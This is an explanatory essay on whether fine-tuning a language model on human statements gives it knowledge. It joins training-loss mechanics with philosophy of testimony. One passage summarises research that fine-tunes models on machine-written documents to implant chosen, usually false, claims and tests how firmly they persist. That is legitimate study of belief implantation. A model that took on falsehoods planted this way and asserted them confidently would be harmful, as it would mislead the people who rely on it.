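# Can a language model acquire knowledge through fine-tuning on human testimony?

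## How a model is trained on statements, and what would show that it had learned from them

People learn much of what they know about history, science and one another from what others tell them, which philosophers call testimony. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Epistemological Problems of Testimony*, testimony is indispensable, but philosophers have had trouble specifying how a hearer learns from a speaker's word. Language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, also draw on large amounts of human writing. Developers can fine-tune an existing model by training it further on a chosen set of statements. The model may then repeat the statements, but it is disputed whether it has come to know the facts in them or has only learned to produce new sentences. The answer depends partly on what training does.

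### Weights, fine-tuning and prompts

A language model is a neural network, a large web of simple arithmetic units joined by connections whose strengths are numbers called weights. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes training as adjusting these weights when the model makes mistakes. Nobody types facts into the weights, and an engineer cannot look up a fact there. The model takes in text as tokens, each a word or a piece of a word, and computes a probability for every token that might come next. To write a reply, the software picks a token according to those probabilities, adds it to the text and runs the computation again.

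Developers first pretrain the network on billions or trillions of examples for weeks or months. This produces a base model, which is a general predictor of text and not yet an assistant. Fine-tuning then changes this model's weights further, using a much smaller set of texts. At this later stage developers usually also apply reinforcement learning, rewarding some of the model's outputs and penalising others. Reinforcement learning can change what a model asserts too, but it uses scores on the model's own outputs, while fine-tuning on testimony uses other people's sentences.

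A user can also paste a statement into the prompt, the text that the model receives when it is used. The model can draw on the statement for as long as it stays there, and the weights do not change. *Improving Latent Generalization Using Test-time Compute* (Chaudhry, Thiagarajan and Lampinen, 2026) calls this in-context learning and contrasts it with in-weights learning, where training has encoded the information in the weights. Some systems fetch relevant texts automatically and place them in the prompt (retrieval augmentation). It is disputed whether a model trained on a text retains what the text was about or just some of its sentences.

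### What the training loss measures

Suppose a fine-tuning set contains the sentence "Ada Lindqvist designed the Corran lighthouse". The claim is invented, so no model can have learned it in pretraining. After the first five words, a model has little basis for predicting "lighthouse", since "bridge", "chapel" and "library" would also fit. If it gives "lighthouse", counted as a single token, a probability of 0.01, its loss on that token is minus the natural logarithm of 0.01, or about 4.6. If training raises the probability to 0.9, the loss falls to about 0.1, and it would reach zero at a probability of 1.

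The loss on a whole text is the sum over its tokens. *The Stepwise Informativeness Assumption* (2026) gives the standard form, in which xₖ is the token at position k:

L = − Σₖ log p(xₖ | x₁, …, xₖ₋₁)

The loss uses a logarithm because the probability of a text is the product of the probabilities of its tokens, each conditional on the tokens before it, and taking logarithms turns that product into a sum. Training adjusts the weights to make the total loss over all the texts in the set as small as possible. At each step, a program calculates how a small change in each weight would alter the loss, then shifts the weights slightly in the direction that lowers it. The push on the correct token's raw score, from which the model computes the token's probability, is proportional to one minus the current probability. For "lighthouse", that quantity falls from 0.99 at the start to 0.1 at the end.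 Once the model predicts the sentence well, further training on it changes the model little, even if the model has not learned other things about the lighthouse.

Fine-tuning on plain documents uses the same loss formula as pretraining. *Principles and Practice of Deep Representation Learning* (2026), a textbook, notes that the field usually reserves the word "pre-training" for minimizing this loss and uses other names for later modifications. Those names mark a stage of development more than a difference in the mathematics. The industry considers this loss important. Pachocki (2026), OpenAI's chief scientist, writes in *Perplexity and Intelligence* that most methods in modern AI harness an intelligence that comes from training a predictor on a very large corpus. In Anthropic's counterpart to that article, *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, Kaplan (2026) describes pretraining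 loss as a measure of how well a raw model compresses the information in text.

The training objective depends only on the text. If "Erik Holm" replaces "Ada Lindqvist" in the statement, the calculation works the same way, whichever of them drew the plans. The formula has no separate term for whether the statement is true, who is speaking, or whether that person was in a position to know. Krestnikov (2026) writes in *Truth as a Compression Artifact in Language Model Training* that "models compress text, not reality", and describes the objective as having no prior toward truth.

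Truth can still affect the loss through the texts, because when most writers get a fact right, the true version is the more likely continuation. If half the documents credit Lindqvist and half credit Holm, a model that can only match those frequencies gives each name a probability of 0.5, and its loss on the name (again treated as one token) settles at about 0.69.

A model can lower its loss on the lighthouse sentence in several ways. It can memorize the string, which *FictionalQA* (Kirchenbauer, Mongkolsupawan and colleagues, 2025) calls verbatim memorization. The paper tests for this by giving the model the beginning of a training text and checking whether it reproduces the rest exactly. Or the model can represent the fact, so that the link between designer and building is available when the wording changes. The paper calls this factual memorization. *PretrainRL* (2026) gives a reason to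 expect some of it, arguing that accurate prediction requires a model to internalize factual knowledge, although the model also learns the biases of its corpus, including how often each fact occurs.

The model can also learn what kind of speaker would make the claim. Suppose the documents that credit Lindqvist all come from harbour archives, and those that credit Holm all come from a forum where hoaxes are common. A model that learns to tell the two styles apart can predict which name a document will give, and so reduce its loss well below 0.69, without determining who designed the lighthouse. Marks, Lindsey and Olah (2026), in *The Persona Selection Model*, hold that models learn to simulate diverse characters in pretraining. In any large corpus, a fair number of those characters will have false beliefs.

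Ravfogel, Yehudai and colleagues (2025), in *Emergence of Linear Truth Encodings in Language Models*, calculate how much a model could reduce its loss by tracking whether a text is truthful. Each text in their toy corpus makes two claims, and either both are correct or both are random. A model that can tell from the first claim which kind of text it has been given will predict the second claim better. With a very large number of possible answers, the reduction in loss equals the binary entropy of the share of truthful texts, ρ, which is −ρ log ρ − (1 − ρ) log(1 − ρ). This is about 0.69 when half the texts are truthful and about 0.06 when 99 in 100 are. Learning to distinguish true from false can therefore reduce the loss even when the loss has no term for truth, and the reduction is largest when the corpus is evenly mixed.

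Any of these routes can lead the model to assign the same token a probability of 0.9, so identifying which one it took requires evidence other than a low loss on the training sentence.

### Human testimony and machine-written substitutes

In everyday English, testimony is what witnesses and experts give in formal settings such as courtrooms. *Testimony*, a handbook chapter on "knowing through being told", describes the wider philosophical use of the word, which is the process by which people gain knowledge or belief from understanding and believing the reports of others, spoken or written, in any setting. Books, newspapers and the internet all count, and so does most of the factual prose in a training corpus. But a language model can't simply be assumed to understand or believe what it is trained on. A more neutral definition is that testimony is a statement, in speech or writing, by which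 someone tells others that something is so.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reviews several stricter definitions of testimony. C. A. J. Coady counts a statement as testimony only if it is evidence for what the speaker asserts, the speaker has the competence or credentials to state it truly, and the audience needs evidence on some unresolved question. Critics reply that a person whom everyone knows to be unreliable on a subject still testifies about it, even though their words are no evidence. Elizabeth Fricker places no restrictions on the subject matter or on the speaker's relation to it. Jennifer Lackey distinguishes speaker testimony, which requires a reasonable intention to convey information, from hearer testimony, which requires only that the hearer reasonably take the act as conveying information, whatever the speaker intended.

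The permissive reading is the practical one for training data, because the corpus includes error-ridden forum posts as well as the harbour archive, and hardly any of the people who wrote either were writing for a model. Lackey's hearer-side condition seems better suited to such writers, but it requires a hearer who can reasonably take words as informative, and whether a model can do so is part of the question.

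Many of the experiments use no human testimony, because researchers have another model write the documents. Kirchenbauer and colleagues had GPT-4o, a model from OpenAI, sketch fictional events and then write about them in the style of news articles, social media feeds, encyclopedia entries, corporate documents and blog posts. They also put the test questions to GPT-4o without the documents, and for their multiple-choice tests kept only those it could not answer. Using fictional events gives researchers more control, because a model is unlikely to have learned the answers in pretraining. Slocum, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *Believe It or Not*, use model-written documents to implant a chosen claim, usually a false one, by a method known as synthetic document fine-tuning.

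Using model-generated text in place of human testimony does little harm in one respect, because the loss depends only on the tokens and their order. The same text, at the same point in training, changes the weights in the same way whoever or whatever wrote it. But documents from a single model are likely to be more uniform than human writing and to contain fewer of the disagreements and half-remembered details that readers use to judge one another. A result about how a model weighs speakers in generated text may therefore not hold for human writing. A generated article about an event that never happened also isn't anyone's sincere attempt to tell people something.

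### Five tests

If completing the sentence is not enough to show that a model has learned that Lindqvist designed the lighthouse, five other tests could provide evidence: recall in new wordings, inference, resistance to unfounded challenge, source sensitivity and internal representation.

The least demanding test is recall in new wordings. The tester asks, "Which building in Corran is Ada Lindqvist's work?", or refers to the designer or the building by a description instead of by name. *Are Large Language Models Truly Smarter Than Humans?* (2026) states that if a model relies on familiar wording, its accuracy should fall when the wording changes but the knowledge required does not. Failure is more informative than success, because a model trained on twenty paraphrases may have memorized twenty strings.

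To test inference, the tester asks for something that follows from the training statements but never appeared among them. Chaudhry and colleagues call success at this latent generalization. In their examples, a model trained on "dogs are a type of mammal" should be able to say that mammals include dogs and, if also told that mammals are warm-blooded, conclude that dogs are too. "Who designed the Corran lighthouse?" also requires a reversal, though it resembles plain recall, because the training sentence goes from the designer to the building. If a separate document reports that the lighthouse is granite, it follows that Lindqvist designed a granite building. *Can a Language Model Learn Facts Continually in Its Weights?* (2026) divides its questions similarly, with recall and paraphrase in one group and application, composition and counterfactuals in the other. Slocum and colleagues test more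 distant inferences by asking for rough numerical estimates that depend on the claim only through several intermediate steps.

A model resists unfounded challenge if it keeps its answer when a user replies, "No, it was Erik Holm", and offers no evidence. Someone who knew the answer would have no reason to change it. Slocum and colleagues use stronger challenges: they tell the model that it was fine-tuned on something false, ask it to find the error in a passage that assumes the claim, or have a second model argue against the claim over four turns. But if the user produces the original drawings with Holm's signature on them, a well-informed model should change its answer, and a model that never gives way has not shown that it knows anything. Slocum and colleagues mostly measure steadfastness about false claims, which is a sign of how deeply training has implanted a claim but is not evidence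 of knowledge.

A model has *usable knowledge* of a true claim if it can recall the claim in new wordings, reason from it, and maintain it when challenged without good grounds. The term describes what the model can do with the information and leaves open whether the model is a knower in the philosopher's sense. The opposite is *surface learning*, in which the model can produce the wording or manner of a statement but cannot use its content.

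A model that learns a true claim well enough to use it might have learned a false one just as readily, so source sensitivity needs a separate test. A researcher could write equal numbers of documents for each designer, attributing the Lindqvist claim to the harbour authority's building records and the Holm claim to an anonymous poster with a history of hoaxes. One copy of the model would be trained on these documents and a second on the same documents with the attributions swapped. If each copy names the designer that its training documents attribute to the records, the reliability of the source made the difference. If both copies answer "Lindqvist", something else did, perhaps that the name was easier to predict.

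Researchers can look for evidence in a model's internal representations without relying on its answers. As a model processes a statement, it produces long lists of intermediate numbers, called activations. Researchers can train a simple classifier, called a linear probe, to separate true statements from false ones using those numbers alone, then check how it classifies the lighthouse sentence before and after fine-tuning. This could expose a model that is only role-playing when it asserts the Lindqvist claim, because its activations would resemble those for a falsehood. The evidence is still indirect. Ravfogel and colleagues describe the "truth" that such probes find as consistency with the majority of examples in the training data, so the sentence might be classified as true merely because most of the documents agreed.

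## Philosophical argument about what a hearer needs in order to know from testimony

Someone who believes everything they hear will acquire many true beliefs, but few philosophers would call all of them knowledge. Philosophers disagree about what else a hearer needs. This matters for fine-tuning because a model might recall a true claim and reason from it, yet have acquired it in a way that would prevent a person from knowing it.

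Hardly any of the literature treats a language model as the hearer. Freiman (2024), in *AI-Testimony, Conversational AIs, and Our Anthropocentric Theory of Testimony*, addresses the more common question of whether a chatbot can testify to its users. Freiman finds that mainstream theories rule this out because they assume that a testifier has intentions, bears responsibility for what it asserts, and is something people can trust and not merely rely on. Freiman proposes a separate category, "AI-testimony", for what chatbots tell people. In training, the roles are reversed, with people testifying and the model as the hearer. Philosophers developed their theories of hearers for human beings and framed them in terms of what the hearer believes. Whether models have beliefs is disputed, so a model's "belief" here means only any settled tendency to treat a claim as true that results from its training.

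### Reasons to trust and the right to trust

Hume gives the classic demanding answer in *Of Miracles* (1748). He argues that nothing in a report itself ties it to the fact it describes. People believe witnesses because they have usually found that reports fit the facts, and they should believe them only as far as that experience supports. Hearers should be less confident when witnesses contradict one another, are few or of doubtful character, have an interest in what they affirm, or speak hesitantly or too vehemently. Hearers should also be less confident the more unusual the reported event is, because their experience of how the world works then counts against their experience of witnesses.

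This position is called reductionism, because it reduces the hearer's justification to perception, memory and inference. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, a hearer needs positive reasons to think the testimony reliable, and those reasons must not ultimately rest on testimony. The hearer must also have no undefeated defeater. A defeater is a reason to give up a belief, either because the claim seems false or because its source seems unreliable. Global reductionists require reasons to think that people generally tell the truth, while local reductionists require reasons to trust the particular speaker on the particular occasion. Elizabeth Fricker, a local reductionist, holds that hearers have a duty to monitor speakers for signs of untrustworthiness and are gullible if they don't.

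Thomas Reid replied to Hume that trust in testimony is strongest in childhood and that experience then limits it. If trust came from experience, he argued, it would grow with experience (quoted in the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Epistemology of Testimony*). Non-reductionists in Reid's tradition hold that a hearer has a presumptive right to believe what people say unless a defeater arises. Tyler Burge calls this right an entitlement, which a hearer can have without being aware of it.

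Both positions face difficult cases. A traveller who asks a passer-by for directions to a hotel in a strange city seems justified in believing the answer despite knowing almost nothing about the passer-by, which counts against reductionism. Jennifer Lackey challenges non-reductionism by imagining that aliens drop a notebook, apparently written in English, which reports that tigers have eaten some of their friends. A reader has no particular reason to trust or doubt the notebook, and Lackey thinks it would be irrational to believe it. Some non-reductionists don't share this intuition.

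C. A. J. Coady argues that nobody has done the checking that Hume requires. Most of what a person counts as confirmation of testimony is more testimony, and Hume himself draws on other people's observations when he describes the experience that supports trust. James Van Cleve answers that he has personally confirmed thousands of reports, such as that the Grand Canyon exists and that there is beer in the fridge. In his view, support for trusting testimony depends on how many of his checks came out well, not on what share of all reports he has checked.

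Van Cleve's answer does not work for a model trained only on text, because the model can check a report only against other reports. A reductionist might turn instead to Tomoji Shogenji, who argues that testimony gains a little confirmation whenever an expectation that rests partly on it comes true. A model in training makes an enormous number of predictions, many of them correct, but they are predictions about text. Their success shows that writers tend to go on as other writers have, which supports the truth of what they write only if agreement among writers is a sign of truth. Sometimes it is. If a shipping clerk, a rival architect and a local newspaper all credit Ada Lindqvist with the Corran lighthouse, and none of them copied from another, their agreement is hard to explain unless she did the work. But a thousand web pages copied from one encyclopedia entry provide about as much evidence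 as the entry alone.

Non-reductionism doesn't require a hearer to check that a speaker is reliable, so a model can meet its conditions more easily. But some non-reductionists, including Sanford Goldberg and David Henderson, require a hearer to watch for defeaters, such as signs that the speaker is unreliable. A model training on a plain document has no point at which it could withhold assent. Hume advised discounting surprising reports, yet training pushes the model harder toward a name that conflicts with everything it has learned than toward one that fits, because the conflicting name starts with a lower probability.

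This does not show that the model is gullible. It may have learned only that harbour archives credit Lindqvist, as a sceptical reader could without believing them. Even if it treats the claim as true wherever the question arises, it is gullible only if it would accept hoaxers' claims as readily as archivists'.

Fricker has also defended a mixed view, on which adults need positive reasons to accept testimony and young children, who are still acquiring their picture of the world, do not. Pretraining and fine-tuning are partly analogous to these two stages. At the start of pretraining a network has no information for assessing a document, but by fine-tuning it has encoded a great deal about who writes what and how often they are right. On the mixed view, credulity would be excusable in the first stage and a fault in the second. The analogy is imperfect because children come to handle what people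 say differently, whereas the training rule for plain documents stays the same.

### Whether a speaker can pass on knowledge she lacks

A second dispute is over the transmission view, on which a speaker passes knowledge to a hearer and can't pass on knowledge they lack. The view's necessity claim is that a hearer knows something from a speaker's testimony only if the speaker knows it. Its sufficiency claim is that if the speaker knows it, and the hearer believes it on the speaker's word and has no undefeated defeaters, then the hearer comes to know it too. Lackey rejects both claims. She thinks testimony can generate knowledge the speaker never had, and her argument rests on a few invented cases.

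#### The creationist teacher

Stella teaches fourth grade. She believes in creationism because of her faith, but she admits that the scientific evidence is against it and thinks she has a duty to teach what the evidence supports. She reads reliable sources, prepares good notes and tells her pupils that modern humans evolved from *Homo erectus*. They believe her. Stella doesn't know this herself, because knowing something requires believing it, but the children seem to know it. Lackey concludes that the necessity claim is false.

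In Lackey's account, whether a hearer can know something from testimony depends on whether the words are reliable. If that is right, a model is no worse off because some of the people who wrote its training documents disbelieved what they wrote. It also should not matter if another model wrote the documents, whether or not models can have beliefs.

Faulkner (2009), in a review of Lackey's *Learning from Words*, replies that the case shows only that the necessity claim should be reworded to say that somebody in the chain must know, even if the last speaker doesn't. The biologists behind Stella's sources know about *Homo erectus*, and her words connect the children to them. Carter and Nickel, in *On Testimony and Transmission*, construct a case to block this reply. Three devout physicists hold a religious tenet that the discovery of a certain particle would undermine. One observes the particle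 and submits the finding to *Nature*, and the other two repeat the experiment as referees and confirm it. None of the three believes the result. Stella, who doesn't believe it either, teaches it in her physics class. If her students know that the particle exists, they know it although nobody earlier in the chain does. Burge, who had defended the chain version, conceded in 2013 that counterexamples of this type defeat it.

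Robert Audi raises the objection that matters most for machine-written training text. Suppose Stella would teach whatever the school required, true or false. Even if what she says happens to be true, her pupils don't know it, because she could easily have taught them a falsehood. If they have grounds to think the school requires only truths, they may know it, but partly because of those grounds and not purely on her word. Carter and Nickel reply that in their case the physics course is an elective, and Stella chooses what to teach. But a model that writes documents for an experiment writes up whatever claim the researcher supplies, and it would have credited Erik Holm with the lighthouse just as fluently. Zimmerman (2008), reviewing *Learning from Words*, accepts that people can learn from speakers who disbelieve their own words, provided that the testimony is "reliable, safe and sensitive".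 Roughly, it must usually be true, it must not be true by luck, and the speaker would not have given it had it been false. Documents written to order fail that standard even when the claim is true, unless someone took care to request only true claims. A developer who fine-tunes a model on checked reference articles comes much closer to meeting it, because the checking makes the articles reliable.

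Lackey has a stranger case, which is even closer to that of a learner that has only words. Bertha has a brain lesion that makes her systematically misidentify animals, and a surgeon has modified it so that she also misreports what she believes, in a way that exactly cancels the error. She always means to lie, but what she says about the animals is always true. Lackey thinks that people can learn about the animals from Bertha. Faulkner agrees, but says that they would be treating her as a thermometer. They would know by induction from the reliability of her output, as one does with any instrument, and he denies that this is distinctively testimonial knowledge. A model could conceivably treat its whole corpus the same way, using sentences as readings that correlate with states of the world. On Faulkner's view, such a model might know that Lindqvist designed the lighthouse without having learned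 it by being told, and tests of usable knowledge would not distinguish this from testimonial knowledge.

#### The persistent believer

As the Stanford Encyclopedia describes the case, an optometrist gives Persia eye drops and warns her that her vision will be unreliable for three hours. He is usually right, but this time the drops have no such effect. Persia ignores the warning, sees a badger in the car park, believes her eyes, and later tells her friend Fred. The warning is a defeater that she has done nothing to answer, so her belief is unjustified and she does not know that there was a badger. Lackey says that Fred, who has never heard of the eye drops and has good reason to trust Persia, does know.

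*In Defence of Transmission* (2015) calls this the most powerful objection to transmission theories and answers it by adding a condition on how the listener comes to believe the speaker. If Lackey is right, though, a listener does not automatically acquire the speaker's defeaters, so a model fine-tuned on a true report need not acquire the doubts that the report's author ought to have had.

A model has read far more than Fred, and its pretraining data may include the equivalent of the optometrist's warning, such as a retraction, a correction or an exposé of the newspaper that ran the story. If the model links the warning to the report, it has a defeater in the ordinary sense, and a good learner would lower its confidence. If training has stored the two without connecting them, the model answers as confidently as Fred, but its position is closer to Persia's. She felt no doubt about the badger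 either, yet the warning still counted against her belief because she had received it and had no answer to it. A defender of the model could say that a warning counts only if the hearer can bring it to mind when it matters, and that text stored in the weights may not meet that condition. On this view, whether the warning counts against the model's belief depends on how well the model can combine what it learned from separate documents, so a model that combined them badly could not be accused of ignoring its evidence.

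#### The compulsively trusting hearer

Quinn is so infatuated with his friend Kevin that he believes whatever Kevin says. Kevin knows that he is moving to Brooklyn and tells Quinn so. Quinn believes him, but would have done so even with overwhelming evidence that Kevin was lying or joking. Lackey concludes that Quinn doesn't know that Kevin is moving, because no counterevidence would have changed his mind, and that the sufficiency claim is therefore false.

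Of Lackey's cases, this one most directly challenges the claim that a model can gain knowledge through fine-tuning. A hearer does not know a claim if they would have accepted it regardless of the evidence against it. Fine-tuning on plain documents raises the probability a model assigns to what the documents say, regardless of the evidence against it. So a model fine-tuned on documents saying that Lindqvist designed the lighthouse does not know that she did, even if it answers questions about her well.

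One reply is that the argument rests on confusing the procedure with the hearer. Quinn's fault lies in his own dispositions. A finished model may well have better ones, and if it gives up the Lindqvist claim when a user produces Holm's signed drawings, it does respond to counterevidence. This reply helps, but it concerns how the model keeps a belief, and Quinn's problem started with how he formed his. If Quinn's infatuation wore off the next morning and he could take evidence against Kevin seriously, he might know about Brooklyn from then on, because he would now keep the belief as a sensible person would. He might instead have to ask again, and Lackey's case doesn't settle which is right.

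Another reply is that people did the discriminating in advance. If developers chose only well-sourced documents, a hoax about Holm would not have reached the model, so the model would not have believed it. Audi's dilemma applies here too, because the developers then get most of the credit. That isn't obviously a reason to deny that the model knows, since a child with careful parents and good schoolbooks also relies on other people's filtering.

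Children also pose a problem for the argument's opening premise. A small child will believe a parent about Australia without being able to weigh evidence that the parent is joking. Anyone who grants that the child knows must explain why Quinn doesn't, perhaps by saying that his trust overrides abilities the child lacks. Van Cleve, a reductionist, is willing to say that children's early beliefs have only a practical justification and no epistemic one. On his view, the comparison with children doesn't help show that a credulous model has knowledge.

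The empirical premise may also be false. Every document changes the weights, but what the model learns from a document could depend on what it already represents about the subject and the source. A model that accepted what was in archives but treated hoaxers' posts as rumour would not be like Quinn, even though the same training rule was applied to the archives and the posts.

### Whether a model is an eavesdropper

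All of this treats testimony as more or less reliable words. Some philosophers think this leaves out what is special about being told something. Moran (2005), in *Getting Told and Being Believed*, distinguishes believing the speaker from believing the statement, and argues that telling someone something gives them a reason for belief that differs in kind from ordinary evidence. Hinchman (2005), in *Telling as Inviting to Trust*, argues that the speaker gives that reason by inviting the hearer's trust. The speaker intends the hearer to gain a reason to believe, and to gain it directly by recognising this intention. If the hearer recognises it, the speaker has told the hearer something rather than merely said it within earshot.

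Philosophers call this the assurance view. A common argument for it is that a fingerprint at an ice cream shop is evidence that someone was there, whether or not they meant to leave it, while an assurance counts in favour of a claim only because the speaker meant it to. Nobody can assure another person of something by accident. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Notes to Epistemological Problems of Testimony* record a further argument by Moran and Benjamin McMyler, that a hearer who believes what a speaker tells them gains a right to complain to the speaker if it proves false, and that this makes sense only if the speaker offered something other than evidence.

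On this view, the writers of most training text were not telling a model anything. Suppose a harbourmaster wrote a letter about a lighthouse, inviting the recipient's trust, and a model was trained on it a century later. *Can Trust Itself Ground a Reason to Believe the Trusted?* (Hinchman, 2012) contrasts trusting a speaker with merely overhearing her. A person who trusts a speaker relies on her attitude towards that reliance. The harbourmaster had no attitude towards a language model's reliance, and the model has no one to complain to if the letter is wrong.

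Some writing, such as an encyclopedia article, seems to offer its assurance to anyone who reads it, and it would be a little arbitrary to limit "anyone" to people. Someone who writes documents specifically for a model to learn from comes even closer to addressing it. Even so, Hinchman's conditions require the hearer to recognise the speaker's intention, and nothing in an update to the weights looks like recognition. When asked, a trained model can often state what a writer was trying to convey and to whom, but this ability could satisfy the condition only if it played some part in how the model learns from the text.

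The best-known objection to the assurance view is Lackey's eavesdropper case. A friend tells you that the ice cream shop is open, and Evelyn overhears. She has the same background information about your friend as you do, she is as good a judge of testimony as you are, and neither of you has any reason for doubt. Only you received an assurance, yet it's hard to see how your belief is better founded than hers. Lackey concludes that the assurance adds nothing to the hearer's justification.

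If she is right, being an eavesdropper doesn't prevent a model from knowing things. But Evelyn does as well as you do because the case stipulates that she is equally discerning, and that would have to be shown for a model. Eavesdroppers also have handicaps that the case leaves out. They can't ask the speaker what she meant, and they may not realise that a remark was a private joke. Much of a training corpus comes from exchanges whose other half is missing.

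A second objection to Hinchman's conditions is that most young children could not meet them. The conditions require a hearer to grasp that the speaker intends the hearer to recognise an intention. Developmental psychologists find that children typically cannot understand such nested states of mind until about five or six, but younger children plainly learn from what their parents tell them. If a three-year-old can learn from testimony without that kind of recognition, lacking it is not enough to disqualify a model.

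### Evidence inherited from many authors

The inheritance view is the transmission view's counterpart for evidence. It holds that whatever evidence justifies the speaker's belief also justifies the hearer's. When a mathematician tells a friend that a theorem she has proved is true, the friend's belief rests on the proof, although the friend has never seen it. The view has an attractive consequence for training. If a model learned of the lighthouse from someone who had studied the drawings, those drawings would justify the model's belief, even if the training text never mentioned them.

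The persistent believer is a problem for this view, since Persia had no justification to pass on and Fred seems justified anyway. Leonard (2018), in *The Transmission View of Testimony and the Problem of Conflicting Justification*, adds an objection that requires more than one speaker. Two detectives investigate the theft of a curry from a restaurant. Dell has excellent evidence that Steph did it alone, and Doris has excellent evidence that Seth did it alone. Both infer that there was exactly one thief, and each tells a third person only that. The third person seems clearly justified in believing two good detectives who agree. But on the inheritance view, that person inherits both Dell's evidence against Steph and Doris's evidence against Seth, which together do not support there having been only one thief, so the view wrongly implies that the third person's belief is unjustified.

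The view that a hearer inherits speakers' evidence faces a problem with as few as two speakers, and a pretrained model has learned from a very large number. Suppose one local historian sees building records that name only Lindqvist, and writes that the lighthouse had a single designer. Another sees plans signed only by Holm and writes the same thing. Neither gives a reason. A model trained on both statements will probably become more confident that there was a single designer, as a human reader would. But if the model inherited the historians' evidence, that evidence taken together would suggest there were two designers.

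A defender might answer that the hearer inherits only the strength of the support for the claim made, not the particular records or plans behind it. That avoids the conflict but gives up most of what distinguished the view, because what the hearer receives then looks much like the reliability of the speaker's words, which is Lackey's account. Leonard's objection therefore does little to change the case for saying that the model has knowledge, but it does weaken the idea that a model trained on experts' testimony also has their reasons. The model probably has those reasons only if they were written down in the text it learned from.

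### Reynolds on inherited and live correction

Reynolds (2026), in *Grounding Without Corrective Control*, comes closer than most of this literature to asking about the model as a learner. The paper grants for the sake of argument that a model's words may refer to things in the world, and asks what could correct the model when it is wrong. Reynolds calls an output "answerable" to a fact to the extent that a mismatch between them can affect what the system produces, accepts or withdraws. One example is a report that a sample contains 3.2 mg of lead. If the report comes from a calibrated instrument with logs and standards, a mistake can be detected in many ways. A text-only system might produce the same sentence because figures like that are common in such reports. The sentence has the same meaning in both cases and may be true in both.

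Human text reflects past corrections by surveyors who remeasured, editors who printed errata, and historians who argued until the weaker account dropped out. Where the effects of those corrections survive data selection and training, the model has what Reynolds calls derivative answerability. Live answerability requires a way for a new discrepancy to affect the model's current output. Training can supply only derivative answerability, because the weights are fixed once it ends.

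Suppose a restorer finds Holm's signature on the original lighthouse drawings a month after training ends. For a system to correct its answer, Reynolds requires five things. News of the find must reach the system, and the system must detect the conflict with its answer. The check must not repeat the error that produced the answer, as it might if the model consulted a second model trained on the same mistaken text. The mismatch must be specific enough to show what needs changing, and the answer must then improve in time to matter. A web search or a user who pastes in the restorer's report could supply the news, but if the system keeps no memory of a user's correction, it will name Lindqvist again to the next user.

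Training on human testimony is not enough to give a model even derivative knowledge. Reynolds points out that a large body of propaganda can leave traces in a model as lasting as those of a scientific literature. Propagandists also revise their texts, but to persuade people or suit the party rather than to be accurate, and a model trained on those texts inherits the results. Fine-tuning data can differ in the same way. Data from an archive that people have checked against the buildings it describes includes the archivists' corrections, whereas documents written to order about an invented event have not been through any such correction.

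Reynolds then argues that the model inherits "artifacts of testimonial practice, not testimonial standing". It is not a normal speaker, because it assumes no responsibility for what it asserts, and not a normal hearer, because it does not trust anyone under the norms that govern trust between people. Reynolds therefore predicts that training will preserve the general patterns of a practice better than its particulars, such as exact quotations, identifiers, who said what, and the defeaters attached to a claim. If so, models would often be in the persistent believer's situation, keeping the report of the badger but losing the optometrist's warning.

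A lack of live correction cannot by itself show that a model lacks knowledge. If a woman reads a sound history of the lighthouse and then moves to an island with no post, no new finding can reach her, yet she still knows who designed the lighthouse. Reynolds does not claim otherwise, and the paper allows that text-only systems can support "genuine epistemic achievements". To conclude that the model lacks knowledge, one would have to add that a knower must be correctable in some stronger sense. The islander might meet even that condition, since she would change her mind for good if a boat brought the news, whereas a model with fixed weights and no memory would change its answer only until the conversation ended.

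Evelyn's case raises an objection to the remark about standing. She doesn't take part in the exchange she overhears, and nobody owes her the truth, but she seems to learn as much as the person addressed. If standing is a matter of what speakers owe hearers, a model can lack it and still pick up the facts. Reynolds could reply that the norms also help hearers gain knowledge, because speakers who expect complaints take more care. That seems true, but the care affects what speakers say, so an eavesdropper benefits too.

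The distinction between routes of correction may also explain no more than a simpler account, on which a model does well when it has the relevant information and badly when it doesn't. Reynolds concedes that this account would predict many of the same results, for instance that looking up records helps with questions about records but not with questions that need a new measurement. The paper proposes experiments to distinguish the two accounts, and reports simulations that test the method of analysis but not real models.

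Some training does correct a model against the facts. When developers reward a model for code that passes tests or for proofs that a checker accepts, the tests or checker can detect errors, and those errors change the weights. Reynolds counts this as real corrective control, but only over what the tests cover and only while training runs. Fine-tuning on plain documents instead reduces the mismatch between the model's prediction and the text. If a developer fine-tunes the model again on an account of the restorer's find, the model may come to credit Holm, but only because a person noticed the error, judged the new evidence sound and wrote it up.

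## Arguments and a survey on whether a language model can be a knower

Philosophers who disagree about testimony mostly assume that the hearer can know things. *The Epistemological Consequences of Large Language Models* (Hila, 2024) describes the orthodox account, on which knowledge is at minimum justified true belief. Fine-tuning can get a model to produce true sentences about the Corran lighthouse, but a sceptic can still object that the model's words aren't about anything, that it doesn't believe them, or that it has no justification for believing them.

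### Whether a model's words are about anything

Bender and Koller (2020), in *Climbing towards NLU*, argue that a system trained only on the form of language cannot learn meaning. They define form as the marks or sounds of language, and meaning as a relation between form and something outside language. They represent this relation as a set of pairs (e, i), where e is an expression and i is what a speaker intends to communicate with it. Understanding an expression means working out i from e, but the training text supplies only e.

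They illustrate this with two English speakers, A and B, who are stranded on separate islands and exchange messages by telegraph. An octopus taps the underwater cable. It knows no English but is very good at statistics, and it learns to predict B's replies. Then it cuts the cable and pretends to be B. It handles small talk well, but when A sends instructions for a coconut catapult and asks how B got on with it, the octopus can only repeat something B often said, such as "Cool idea, great job!" Later, a bear attacks A, who has only some sticks and asks for help making a weapon. The octopus has no idea what sticks or bears are and can't help. Bender and Koller gave A's request for help with the bear to GPT-2, an OpenAI model from 2019, which answered, "You're not going to get away with this!"

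Current chatbots give sensible answers to requests like A's, so the story no longer describes how they behave. This doesn't refute the argument, because the argument covers only systems trained purely to predict strings, and developers also train chatbots with rewards and often with images. Bender and Koller allow that this richer data can convey some meaning. But fine-tuning on plain statements adds only more strings, so if Bender and Koller are right, a model that had learned no meaning in pretraining would learn none from the sentence about Ada Lindqvist either.

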